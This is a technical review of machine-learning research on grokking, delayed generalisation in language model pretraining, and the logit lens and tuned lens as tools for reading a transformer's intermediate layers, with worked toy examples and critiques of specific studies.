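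The network would need a number of examples proportional to D² to learn the target with its initial features alone, but a number proportional to D is enough if it can learn features. Kumar and colleagues expected grokking between these two amounts. In their runs, the network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without delay with 500.

The network needs no weight decay for this. In ridge regression, the gradients stay in the same subspace throughout training, so only weight decay can change the weights outside it. In a network, the gradient directions change as the weights move, so gradient descent can move the weights out of the original subspace as long as some training loss remains. The weight norm rose during grokking in this experiment, and also in a two-layer MLP that grokked addition modulo 23 when trained on 90% of the addition table with plain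 gradient descent and no weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues present these runs as counterexamples to explanations based on weight norm. The runs show that a network can grok without its weight norm falling, but they are weaker evidence against the efficiency theory, which describes training with weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the network's initial features suited the task. They kept the architecture and a set of random inputs fixed, ranked patterns of labels for those inputs by how easily the untrained network's features could produce them, and trained on one pattern at a time. The network generalised at once on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th.

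### Laziness in a transformer

The output scale α also controls the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. Kumar and colleagues found no grokking at α = 0.15 and longer delays at larger values. Raising the weight decay had the opposite effect. With α at 0.5, increasing the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

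They suggest that weight decay shortens the delay by pushing the network out of the lazy regime. They cite a proof that the kernel of the lazy model, which measures how similar the gradients at two inputs are, changes at a rate proportional to the weight decay. This predicts a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, as do ridge regression and the norm argument in *Omnigrok*. The inverse relationship that several groups have measured therefore doesn't help distinguish between the three explanations.

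Kumar and colleagues tested for laziness more directly by comparing the transformer with its linear approximation. The transformer's loss soon departed from the approximation even though the network went on to grok. This contradicts the simple version of their account, because the network was not lazy for the whole time that it was memorising. They conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is a sufficient mechanism for delayed generalisation but not a necessary one. Changing α in this transformer also changes how large the weights must be to produce given logits, and so how strongly weight decay opposes those logits. The experiment shows that the output scale controls the delay, but it can't separate the effect of laziness from that of weight decay.

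There is also no proof yet that a change from lazy to rich training causes grokking in a neural network, and Xu and colleagues list this as an open problem. They attempted a proof with a two-layer network but could not rule out that many neurons, each staying close to its starting weights, would together generalise early.

### Signal, noise and a misplaced boundary

In ridge regression, a single slow process separates training error from test error. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a classifier in which learning the useful signal and getting rid of noise are separate processes. Each label y is +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals g·y for a small signal strength g, so it always reveals the label. The other d inputs, z, are random numbers unrelated to the label, which they call nuisance features. The model is

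f = uv(gy) + w·z

and r = guv measures how much the core feature contributes to the answer. The core weight is a product of two parameters, which makes it slow to grow from a small value.

With few training examples, the nuisance features match the labels partly by chance. The weights w adjust to these coincidences quickly. Suppose there are 400 examples and 360 nuisance features. The nuisance features can then account for about 90% of the variation in the training labels, which is enough to classify roughly 99.9% of the training examples correctly while r is still almost zero. The remaining share, q ≈ 0.1, is the only part of the labels that still drives the core feature's growth:

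dr/dt = 2gr(q(1 − r) − λ/g)

Without weight decay (λ = 0), this growth takes time on the order of 1/(gq), so a weak signal still causes a long delay.

As r grows, the nuisance weights have less left to fit and shrink in proportion to 1 − r. Test accuracy depends on r/‖w‖, the ratio of the signal's contribution to that of the nuisance weights. In this example, 95% test accuracy requires r to reach about 0.83.

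Weight decay can prevent generalisation here. In the equation, r settles at 1 − λ/(gq), or at zero if that number is negative. With g = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 lets r reach 0.9, which is enough for the 95% target, but a weight decay of 0.001 reduces r to zero. A weak input needs large weights to have any influence, and weight decay penalises those weights. The correct rule therefore needs larger weights than the alternative, the reverse of what the efficiency theory assumes about modular addition.

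The two processes separate further when the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples. In one set of runs with 395 nuisance features and 400 examples, some combinations of nuisance weights relaxed so slowly that they could still hold test accuracy down as the core coefficient approached its correct value of 1. With more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance weights can fit every label by themselves. In the limit of a weak signal and weak weight decay, this leaves no error for the core feature to reduce, and test accuracy ends at chance.

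Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find another source of delay in a linear classifier trained without weight decay. The two classes are separable and the best boundary passes through the origin, so the correct bias (the constant added to the weighted sum) is zero. The weights approach the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. At first all the training examples influence the bias, but later almost all the influence comes from the support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary. If the support vectors are unevenly divided between the classes, they can pull the bias away from zero after the model already fits its training data.

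The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where b is the bias and w the weights. The bias stays bounded while the norm of the weights keeps growing, so the boundary returns to the origin. It returns slowly because the norm grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. With a constant bias, the distance at step 1,000 doesn't halve until about step 1,000,000.

The test set determines whether this delay is visible, because a slightly misplaced boundary changes predictions only for inputs close to it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarises what appears to be an earlier version of this analysis. In that version, the slow correction usually did not produce grokking on ordinary test data, but it did when many test examples lay near the boundary.

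### Delay without an algorithm, and an algorithm without delay

These models support the view that grokking is a by-product of initialisation and hyperparameters. A ridge regression model can grok without finding an algorithm. Starting it from zero instead of from random weights removes the delay completely, and reducing the weight decay extends the delay without limit. Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking is not an inherent failure of deep learning and can be avoided without fundamental changes to architectures or training algorithms. Results from transformers also support this view. A single multiplier on the output removed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' network, and Yildirim's length-limited networks learned a Fourier circuit without a delay, so a network can find the algorithm without grokking.

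On this view, a long flat stretch in a test curve is not evidence that anything as complex as a new circuit is forming, because the growth of a Fourier circuit and the decay of unused random weights can produce the same curve.

Explaining the delay does not explain what the transformer learns. The linear models start with the useful features, and Gning and Dohmatob explicitly set aside the problem of finding the relevant feature to study how its influence grows. In ridge regression, the part of the solution that the data determine is complete as soon as the training error is low, and the rest of the run only removes noise. This resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition, but ridge regression has no counterpart to the preceding phase, in which the Fourier circuit forms. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial network comes closer because it has to discover the direction β, but their account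 does not predict that a transformer will place numbers on circles, or which frequencies it will use.

Leon suggests that existing explanations may describe different aspects of one process at different levels of analysis. This fits the lazy-to-rich account and the Fourier circuit well, since the lazy-to-rich account covers when features change and the Fourier circuit describes what they become. It is less convincing for ridge regression, because some of the predictions drawn from it fail for transformers. For example, a smaller training set lengthened the delay in both the ridge simulations and Power and colleagues' permutation experiments, but in the ridge simulations this was mainly because the model fitted its training data sooner, while in the permutation experiments it was because generalisation came later.

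Ridge regression also has only one best solution for a given training set and weight decay, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. But on small training sets, Varma and colleagues' transformers reached a lower training loss when training started from grokked weights than when it started from random ones, so the final solution depended on the starting point.

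## Looking for grokking in language model pretraining

In the experiments so far, researchers trained small models many times on the same few examples and tested them on held-out cases. The standard definition of grokking does not fit pretraining well, where a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The model often trains on its text only about once, so it has no long period of further training on examples it has already fitted. It also never fits the text completely, because several words could reasonably follow a phrase like "She put the kettle on the", and a single pass does not bring the loss on such text to zero.

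Language model pretraining also has no test set in the usual sense. Developers evaluate models on benchmarks, such as collections of maths problems, that differ considerably from most of the training text. A low score may only mean that the model has not yet learned a skill the benchmark requires. A high score can also be misleading, because benchmark questions or close copies of them may appear in the training text.

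### Sentence structure as an intermediate case

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, studied tasks that lie between modular arithmetic and pretraining: turning statements into questions, changing the tense of a verb, and closing nested brackets. In the question task, the correct question for "The dog that can swim has eaten" starts with "has", the auxiliary of the main clause. A model that moves the first auxiliary would start with "can". Moving the first auxiliary and moving the main clause's auxiliary both gave the right answer on all the training sentences, but only the second rule worked on the final test.

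Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers, using ten random seeds for each depth. When training reached the point where earlier researchers had stopped, the best depth averaged less than 40% on the question test and less than 50% on the tense test. By the end of training at step 300,000, these averages had risen to nearly 90% and nearly 80%. They call this structural grokking.

This late improvement differs from grokking on a table of sums because the models were not memorising before it. They already did well on held-out sentences of the same kind as those in training, which a model can do by moving the first auxiliary. On the question task, the training loss went flat at around step 10,000. At 8 sentences per step, the model had by then read about 80,000 sentences, fewer than the 100,000 in the training set. The delay is therefore between one kind of generalisation and another.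 *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a follow-up that stresses the role of the training data, also distinguishes this change of rule from classic grokking.

On the question and tense tasks, models of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed. Models of the successful depth also scored highest on a measure of how well a tree-shaped process, which combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences, can approximate their computation. Weight norms grew at every depth, so they did not distinguish the models that generalised from those that failed.

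### Dating memorisation in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They revised the study for a conference as *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026). They used ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, and drew 10,000 training texts each for maths, code, commonsense and organic chemistry.

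A text counts as memorised from the first checkpoint t at which, there and at every later checkpoint,

ℓ(θ_t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(θ_t) − ℓ(θ_T)| ≤ δ

Here ℓ is the average loss per token on that text and θ_T are the weights at the final checkpoint. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each subject, so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the final checkpoint. In a robustness check on the chemistry texts, they varied ε from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 1.5 or 2.0, the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 22% or 14% (as a geometric mean), so it may be unable to recite a text that counts as "memorised".

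To determine when generalisation occurred, they first briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. They counted a test question as solved from the first checkpoint after which the answers stayed correct, with at most one error. They discarded the 10% of test questions that a detection method rated most likely to have been in the training data.

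They then grouped the training texts by memorisation date and the test questions by the date they were solved. An algorithm matched the groups one to one so that the total similarity in meaning was as high as possible. These are the four pairs they show for maths:

| Texts memorised from step | Matching questions solved from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
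| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues describe local grokking, in which a model memorises and then generalises from different groups of data at different times. The model as a whole therefore never makes the single jump in generalisation seen in small networks.

### Grokking or different speeds of learning?

The first pair in the table shows the main difficulty, which is that a text may count as memorised before the model has read it. If OLMoE read its corpus about once and in random order, by step 5,000 it had read only about 0.5% of the texts it would see by step 1,100,000, so it had probably not yet read most of the texts that count as memorised from step 5,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model reads it, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. A low loss on unread text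 shows that the text is easy to predict from what the model has already learned.

The shapes of the curves are also weak evidence, because the selection guarantees that every training group has a flat loss, and every test group has high accuracy, after its date. Li and colleagues also concentrated on texts memorised early, which leaves more time for the matching questions to be learned later. If there were a test group for each of the nine checkpoints before the last, matching the four training groups to these at random would give an average delay of about 305,000 steps, compared with 335,000 in the table.

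The matching does seem to capture something, since texts memorised later go with questions solved later. Random matching would have only a 1 in 24 chance of putting four groups in the right order. But ordinary learning would produce the same pattern if difficult maths texts resemble difficult maths questions and the model takes longer to learn both.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly removing some texts from the corpus before training, then comparing the model's loss on these with its loss on similar texts that it did train on. In grokking, the loss would fall first on the trained texts and, after a delay, on the removed texts. If the model is just learning some material faster than other material, the two losses would fall together. In single-pass training, researchers could run a partial version of this control without retraining, because at any given checkpoint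 the model has not yet trained on the texts scheduled for later in the run. Li and colleagues' criterion does not distinguish between texts the model has trained on and texts it has not.

### Routes through the experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues argue that the routes different texts take through the experts overlap more after memorisation, and that this accompanies generalisation.

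For each text, they rank the experts in a layer by average routing weight and keep the top experts until their weights add up to more than 0.7. They list these experts layer by layer in a string, which they call the text's pathway. The distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. For example, changing "3,1-7" into "3,2-7" takes one substitution.

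The average distance between texts is low early in pretraining, when most texts take nearly the same route. It then rises, and falls again after memorisation. It does not fall steadily for pairs of one maths text and one code text, which is evidence against a change in routing across the whole model. The changes are small, though, with the average over all four subjects staying between roughly 525 and 555, a range of about 6%. Much of the routing also settles early. *Ban&Pick* (2025) reports that OLMoE's developers found about 60% of routing decisions had settled after 1% of pretraining, and *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports early settling in another family of models.

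The second measure, pathway consistency, follows one text from layer to layer. Each router has a weight vector for every expert. Averaging these vectors according to the text's routing weights gives one vector e_l for layer l. With L layers, the measure is

C = 1 − (1/(L − 1)) Σ cos(e_l, e_(l+1)) / max_l cos(e_l, e_(l+1))

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. A low C means that the routing changes smoothly from one layer to the next.

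These are the correlations with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| Measure | Maths | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.947 | −0.929 | −0.982 | −0.925 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.925 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| Training loss | −0.044 | −0.068 | 0.643 | 0.794 |
| Validation loss | 0.480 | 0.547 | −0.575 | −0.334 |

The routing measures track accuracy much better than the losses do, but the evidence comes from very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues left out the checkpoints before accuracy began its sustained rise, and the rank correlations they report are consistent with only four to six checkpoints per subject. With four points, a correlation of −0.947 is just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Over such a short series, any quantity that moves steadily in one direction, such as the number of training steps, will correlate strongly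 with rising accuracy. Li and colleagues do not compare their measures with the number of training steps.

The signs are also puzzling. By the formula, smoother routing means a lower C, so C should fall as accuracy rises, yet the correlation is positive. Li and colleagues may have reversed the sign for the table, which would be harmless. Or the two rows may be swapped, which would mean pathway distance rose with accuracy, the opposite of their claim. In their scatter plots, the pathway distance axis has values around 0.3 and the consistency axis has values around 690, so at least those labels appear to be swapped.

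Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on nanoMoE, a 55-million-parameter model they trained themselves, and report the same pattern. They tested the model on benchmarks without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't explain that result. They also prove a bound that links simpler routing to better generalisation. The bound assumes a single layer, a frozen router and experts that stay close to their initial weights, so it can't describe routes that change during training.

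### Other claims about pretraining

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that the pretraining loss falls quickly, while the ability to copy from earlier text lags behind and then rises abruptly. The loss is an average over every kind of prediction, so it can fall quickly while one skill is still missing. The paper also claims that copying resembles grokking because the amount of data does not affect how quickly either develops. The claim about grokking conflicts with Power and colleagues' permutation experiments, in which grokking took much longer with less data.

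In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues use "grokking" for a change that depends on dataset size. They estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on larger datasets memorise more until this capacity is full, then memorise less about individual texts as they begin to generalise. Grokking in this sense doesn't require a delay after the model has fitted its training data.

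Two studies described by Barez and colleagues give better evidence that internal changes can come before new abilities, whether or not those changes are called grokking. In one, attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before scores on a grammar benchmark improved. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual performance was flat. Barez and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from small grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining.

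In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) come closest so far to having a training set and a test set within pretraining. They object that Li and colleagues defined grokking without a validation split and fine-tuned the checkpoints, which makes it unclear what pretraining alone had produced. For their own main experiments, they trained a 60-million-parameter model three times, each for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text.

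They tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and the same sentence with "sketches". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. From each pair, they extracted the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version occurred word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed. The lag is the number of training steps between the model reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed pairs.

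Only six of the 67 sets of sentence pairs met their criteria, which excluded sets that the model learned too early or never learned well. To check for chance, they compared each lag with those from 1,000 random splits of the same size:

| Grammatical test | Lag in steps | Significant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
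| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" with raising verbs | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

The difference in log-probability between the two sentences, a continuous measure, generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement does not come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. The lag also appeared in models with 35 million and 130 million parameters, though its length varied.

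This is stronger evidence for delayed generalisation than the OLMoE study, but it does not show that the models memorised first. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a model with 60 million parameters could store only about one bit per training token. A pair also counts as exposed from the start even if its phrase first occurs at step 1,900. Muckatira and colleagues point out that unexposed pairs are not new grammar, since the same rule may have appeared in other training sentences.

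Word frequency could explain much of the lag. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to contain common words, and a model has more chances to learn how common words behave. The random splits don't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. A direct test would be to delete a random half of the exposed phrases from the training text and retrain the model. If the lag comes from having seen the exact phrases, the deleted ones should fall behind the rest. If it comes from word frequency, the two halves should improve together. Muckatira and colleagues trained their models on a single graphics card, so the test would take fairly little compute.

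## The logit lens on GPT-2

The logit lens needs only one checkpoint, whereas studies of grokking need more. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's language model GPT-2. A commenter later noted that a paper on BERT, another early transformer, had described essentially the same technique a few months before.

### Stopping the model early

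The logit lens treats an intermediate state h_l as if it were the final one:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain what this leaves out. The final state is h_l plus everything that the later blocks add, so the model's actual logits are

z = W_U norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)))

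The lens sets all the F terms to zero. It gives the prediction that the model would make if no later block changed the state. (The plots in the original post also left out the learned scale and shift of the normalisation. Later versions, such as the one that Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, built for newer models, apply the full normalisation.)

A toy model with two-dimensional states, three words and no normalisation shows the calculation. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (−1, −1) for "banana". A word's logit is the dot product of its row with the state, so for the state (0.5, 0.6) the logit of "banana" is −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1. Later blocks then change this state to (2, 0.5).

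| | Paris | London | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at (0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Probabilities | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Logits at (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Probabilities | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The top word changes from "London" to "Paris", which was already a close second in the earlier state. Looking only at the top words could give the false impression that the model had first given the wrong city a clear lead.

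### Three measures of change

The post used the largest GPT-2, which has 1.558 billion parameters, 48 blocks, states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its main test text was an excerpt from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At each position in the text, nostalgebraist compared the layers in three ways.

The first was the top token at each layer. The second was the rank at each layer of the token that the model finally put first. In the toy model, "Paris" has rank 2 in the earlier state and rank 1 in the later one. The third was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities at once:

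D(p_L ‖ p_l) = Σ p_L(i) ln(p_L(i) / p_l(i))

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows when layer l gives little probability to tokens that have high probability in the final output. For the two toy states it is 0.31.

All three measures compare a layer with the model's own final output, which may be wrong. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" in some middle layers and a comma at the final layer, but the next word in the abstract was "billion".

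In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style. Many early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the start of "autoregressive", it showed "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final answer was usually near the top of the ranking, and the later layers mostly adjusted the order and the probabilities. The KL divergence fell fairly smoothly. Some of these stages were missing at some positions.

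### Is the refinement real?

The post described this as the gradual refinement of a guess, based on a few passages. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the post gave no quantitative evidence. They measured refinement in four models, including the largest GPT-2, using the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer.

In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. Nearly 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. Words such as "the" first became the top guess at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

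By contrast, most of the plain logit lens's top tokens in the early layers were outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because most of the vocabulary is too. A readout that picked tokens almost at random would give the same result, so the early nonsense in GPT-2 may come from the lens and not from what the model is computing. If the final prediction shows up in the lens only in late layers, that is also uncertain evidence that the model reached it late. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, trained linear maps from earlier layers to the last one and found that GPT-2's final output was often already predictable in early layers.

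Gupta and colleagues also found evidence of stages without using a lens. They ran a model on a question whose answer was "positive" or "negative", and copied its state at the answer position into a run on a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. So the kind of answer was not fixed until the later layers. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the allowed answers at the top. The two layers didn't match in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked among the top words.

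Belrose and colleagues tested whether each block in Pythia-6.9B slightly improves the prediction by comparing the block's addition to the stream with the gradient of the loss. If it does, the addition should point slightly against the gradient, and in every layer it did so at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never larger than 0.05 in magnitude, but random vectors with that many dimensions would almost never reach even 0.001. They also deleted one block at a time. Only deleting the first block did serious damage, as we would expect if the later blocks make small corrections to the stream.

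### The disappearing input

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so applying the lens to the embedding before the first block gives nearly all the probability to the input token itself. After the first block, the distribution already resembled the final output more than it resembled the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual changeover in the middle of the network and concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once.

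The lens output was hard to reconcile with the model's ability to copy words from earlier in a prompt. One test prompt began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter." A second sentence repeated "when people say", and the model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. But "plasma" ranked low in the lens output at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word from the first sentence to be able to copy it.

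Readers of the post noticed a problem with the measurement. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the toy model, it is 0.31 from the later state to the earlier one and 0.39 the other way round. The raw embedding gives almost all the probability to the input token and almost none to the tokens that the final output favours, so its divergence from the final output is very large. Almost any change that spreads the probability more widely will sharply reduce this divergence, whether or not the input has been lost.

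nostalgebraist then measured the divergence from the input to each layer, D(p_0 ‖ p_l), which is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that layer l gives to the input token. There was still a jump after the first block, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. At the first "plasma" in the prompt, the word stayed strikingly well preserved through the layers. An addendum to the post corrects the original claim and suggests that early layers may preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them. This doesn't explain why the two tokens of "GPT" were poorly preserved at their first appearance in the abstract.

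A low rank for the input token would not prove that the input is gone, because the state may represent it in some way other than a high logit for that token. One commenter proposed training a linear model to reconstruct the input from each layer, which would directly test whether the input is still represented.

### Why the lens works at all

The lens could have failed on GPT-2. A transformer could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 with each layer rotating its vector before passing it on, as long as the next layer took the rotation into account. The lens would then fail even though no information was lost. For example, rotating the toy state (2, 0.5) by a quarter turn gives (−0.5, 2), and the lens puts "London" first. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues' rotation of the residual stream does not change the lens readings, because it applies the same rotation everywhere, including to W_U.

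The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its states like this. One is the residual connection, which adds each block's output to its input. A block can therefore easily leave the state unchanged, and the stream tends to keep the same directions from layer to layer unless there is a reason to change them. To produce the quarter turn above, a block would have to add (−2.5, 1.5), a vector longer than the state.

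The other reason is weight decay, which favours many small changes over one large one. If a single weight of 1 makes the whole change, the sum of squared weights is 1. If four layers each contribute a quarter of the change with a weight of ¼, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = ¼.

This second argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a layer's contribution is proportional to a single weight, whereas an MLP multiplies by one matrix and then by another. If the contribution is the product ab of two weights, the smallest possible value of a² + b² for a contribution of size s is 2s. Four contributions of ¼ then have the same minimum sum of squared weights as one contribution of 1, so weight decay favours neither. The residual connection is probably the better explanation.

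It makes a shared set of directions likely but doesn't guarantee one. Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several others, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT.

### What each component adds

The logit lens shows the running total of the logits at a given depth. Researchers use direct logit attribution to find what a single block, attention head or MLP added to that total, by applying the unembedding matrix to that component's output alone. For example, the toy model's change from (0.5, 0.6) to (2, 0.5) could happen within one block, with the attention layer adding (0.5, 0.3) and the MLP adding (1, −0.4).

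| Contribution | Paris | London | Paris minus London |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the block | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Attention layer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MLP | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| State after the block | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A lens applied after the attention layer would read the state (1, 0.9) and show "Paris" taking the lead, but direct logit attribution shows that the MLP supplied most of the final margin. This calls for caution about a rule of thumb in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues. They suggest that if "Paris" jumps from rank 100 to rank 1 at layer 14, the components of that layer are probably responsible for retrieving the fact. A component can also change the ranking with a small contribution after other components have closed most of the gap.

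The normalisation makes the attribution approximate. Van Duijn and colleagues write the attribution as norm(F_l) multiplied by W_U, but taken literally, this would rescale every component to about the same size, and the contributions would no longer add up. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) instead divides every component by the same number, the one the model uses to normalise its final state. In one of its examples, the contributions add up to within 0.04 of a true margin of 4.31 logits.

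*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked such attributions by intervention. It replaced a component's output only along the direct path to the logits, and computed the logits with and without the replacement using the model's real normalisation. The results differed from the simple projections mainly in size.

Even an exact attribution covers only the direct effect on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that applying the unembedding matrix misses any effect a state has by changing what later layers compute. In the "plasma" prompt, the state at the first "plasma" affects the prediction at the end of the second sentence only through later attention layers, so neither method shows this effect when applied to the first "plasma".

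### Decoding by contrasting layers

If later layers improve on earlier guesses, the change between them might be a better guide to the right answer than the final output alone. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) bases a text-generation method on this idea. In its example, about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout the layers, presumably because it is a plausible word there, but the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", grows in the higher layers.

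DoLa uses the logit lens to get a distribution from each of a set of earlier layers and picks the layer M whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token x by

ln(p_L(x) / p_M(x))

and applies softmax to the scores. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 40% at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 3% to 30%. The final output favours "Seattle", but the ratios are 1 and 10, so DoLa gives "Olympia" 91% if these are the only candidates. Without a further rule, an absurd token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would beat both, with a ratio of 1,000. DoLa therefore excludes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.

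Chuang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. It raised the share of free-form answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four sizes of Meta's first Llama model.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the multiple-choice part of the test on ten models. They also corrected the scoring. Chuang and colleagues had added up the log ratios over the tokens of an answer without first applying softmax, which could reward or punish an answer for its length. This table gives the share of probability that each model assigned to the true answers:

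| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The figure for Llama 1 was 0.64 with the original scoring. The gain in Llama 1 is real but smaller than first reported, and only Pythia shows a similar one. Pythia's accuracy on a second factual test fell from 51% to 48%. Da Silva and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy at picking the single best answer to the same questions. This should have favoured DoLa on that measure, but that accuracy also rose only in Llama 1 and Pythia.

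They think the method fails because it wrongly assumes that facts emerge gradually. When they plotted the lens probabilities layer by layer, the probabilities of the true and false answers both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. Before that layer, the logit lens shows little that would help to tell a true answer from a false one.

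## The tuned lens and changes of representation between layers

On GPT-2, the logit lens usually shows sensible guesses by the middle layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues could interpret nothing before layer 21. Their readout even included a repair that nostalgebraist had proposed for this family of models in 2021, which runs the model's last block on the intermediate state before scoring it:

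W_U norm(h_l + F_(L−1)(h_l))

The lens fails in another way on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token is often the input token. For the prompt "She put the kettle on the", a lens with this fault would show "the" in layer after layer, so we couldn't tell whether the model was moving towards predicting "stove".

### A bias towards some tokens

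Even where the logit lens gives plausible words, it can systematically favour some of them. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token v over many positions in many texts, once for the model's final output, p̄(v), and once for the lens at layer l, q̄_l(v). The bias is the KL divergence between the two averages:

Σ p̄(v) log₂(p̄(v) / q̄_l(v))

If there are only two tokens, and the model gives each of them 50% on average while the lens gives them 10% and 90%, the bias is 0.74 bits. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave the tokens the model favours about 16 to 32 times too little probability (as a geometric mean). For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

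A bias this large makes it hard to interpret the layers as successive guesses. If the lens consistently underrates commas at layer 10, they will tend to rise in the ranking after that layer whatever the text is about. Belrose and colleagues compare this to a gambler whose opinions always shift in the same direction, so anyone who knows the direction can bet against the gambler and win.

However, low bias does not guarantee a good lens. A lens that ignored its input and always gave the model's average output would have no bias.

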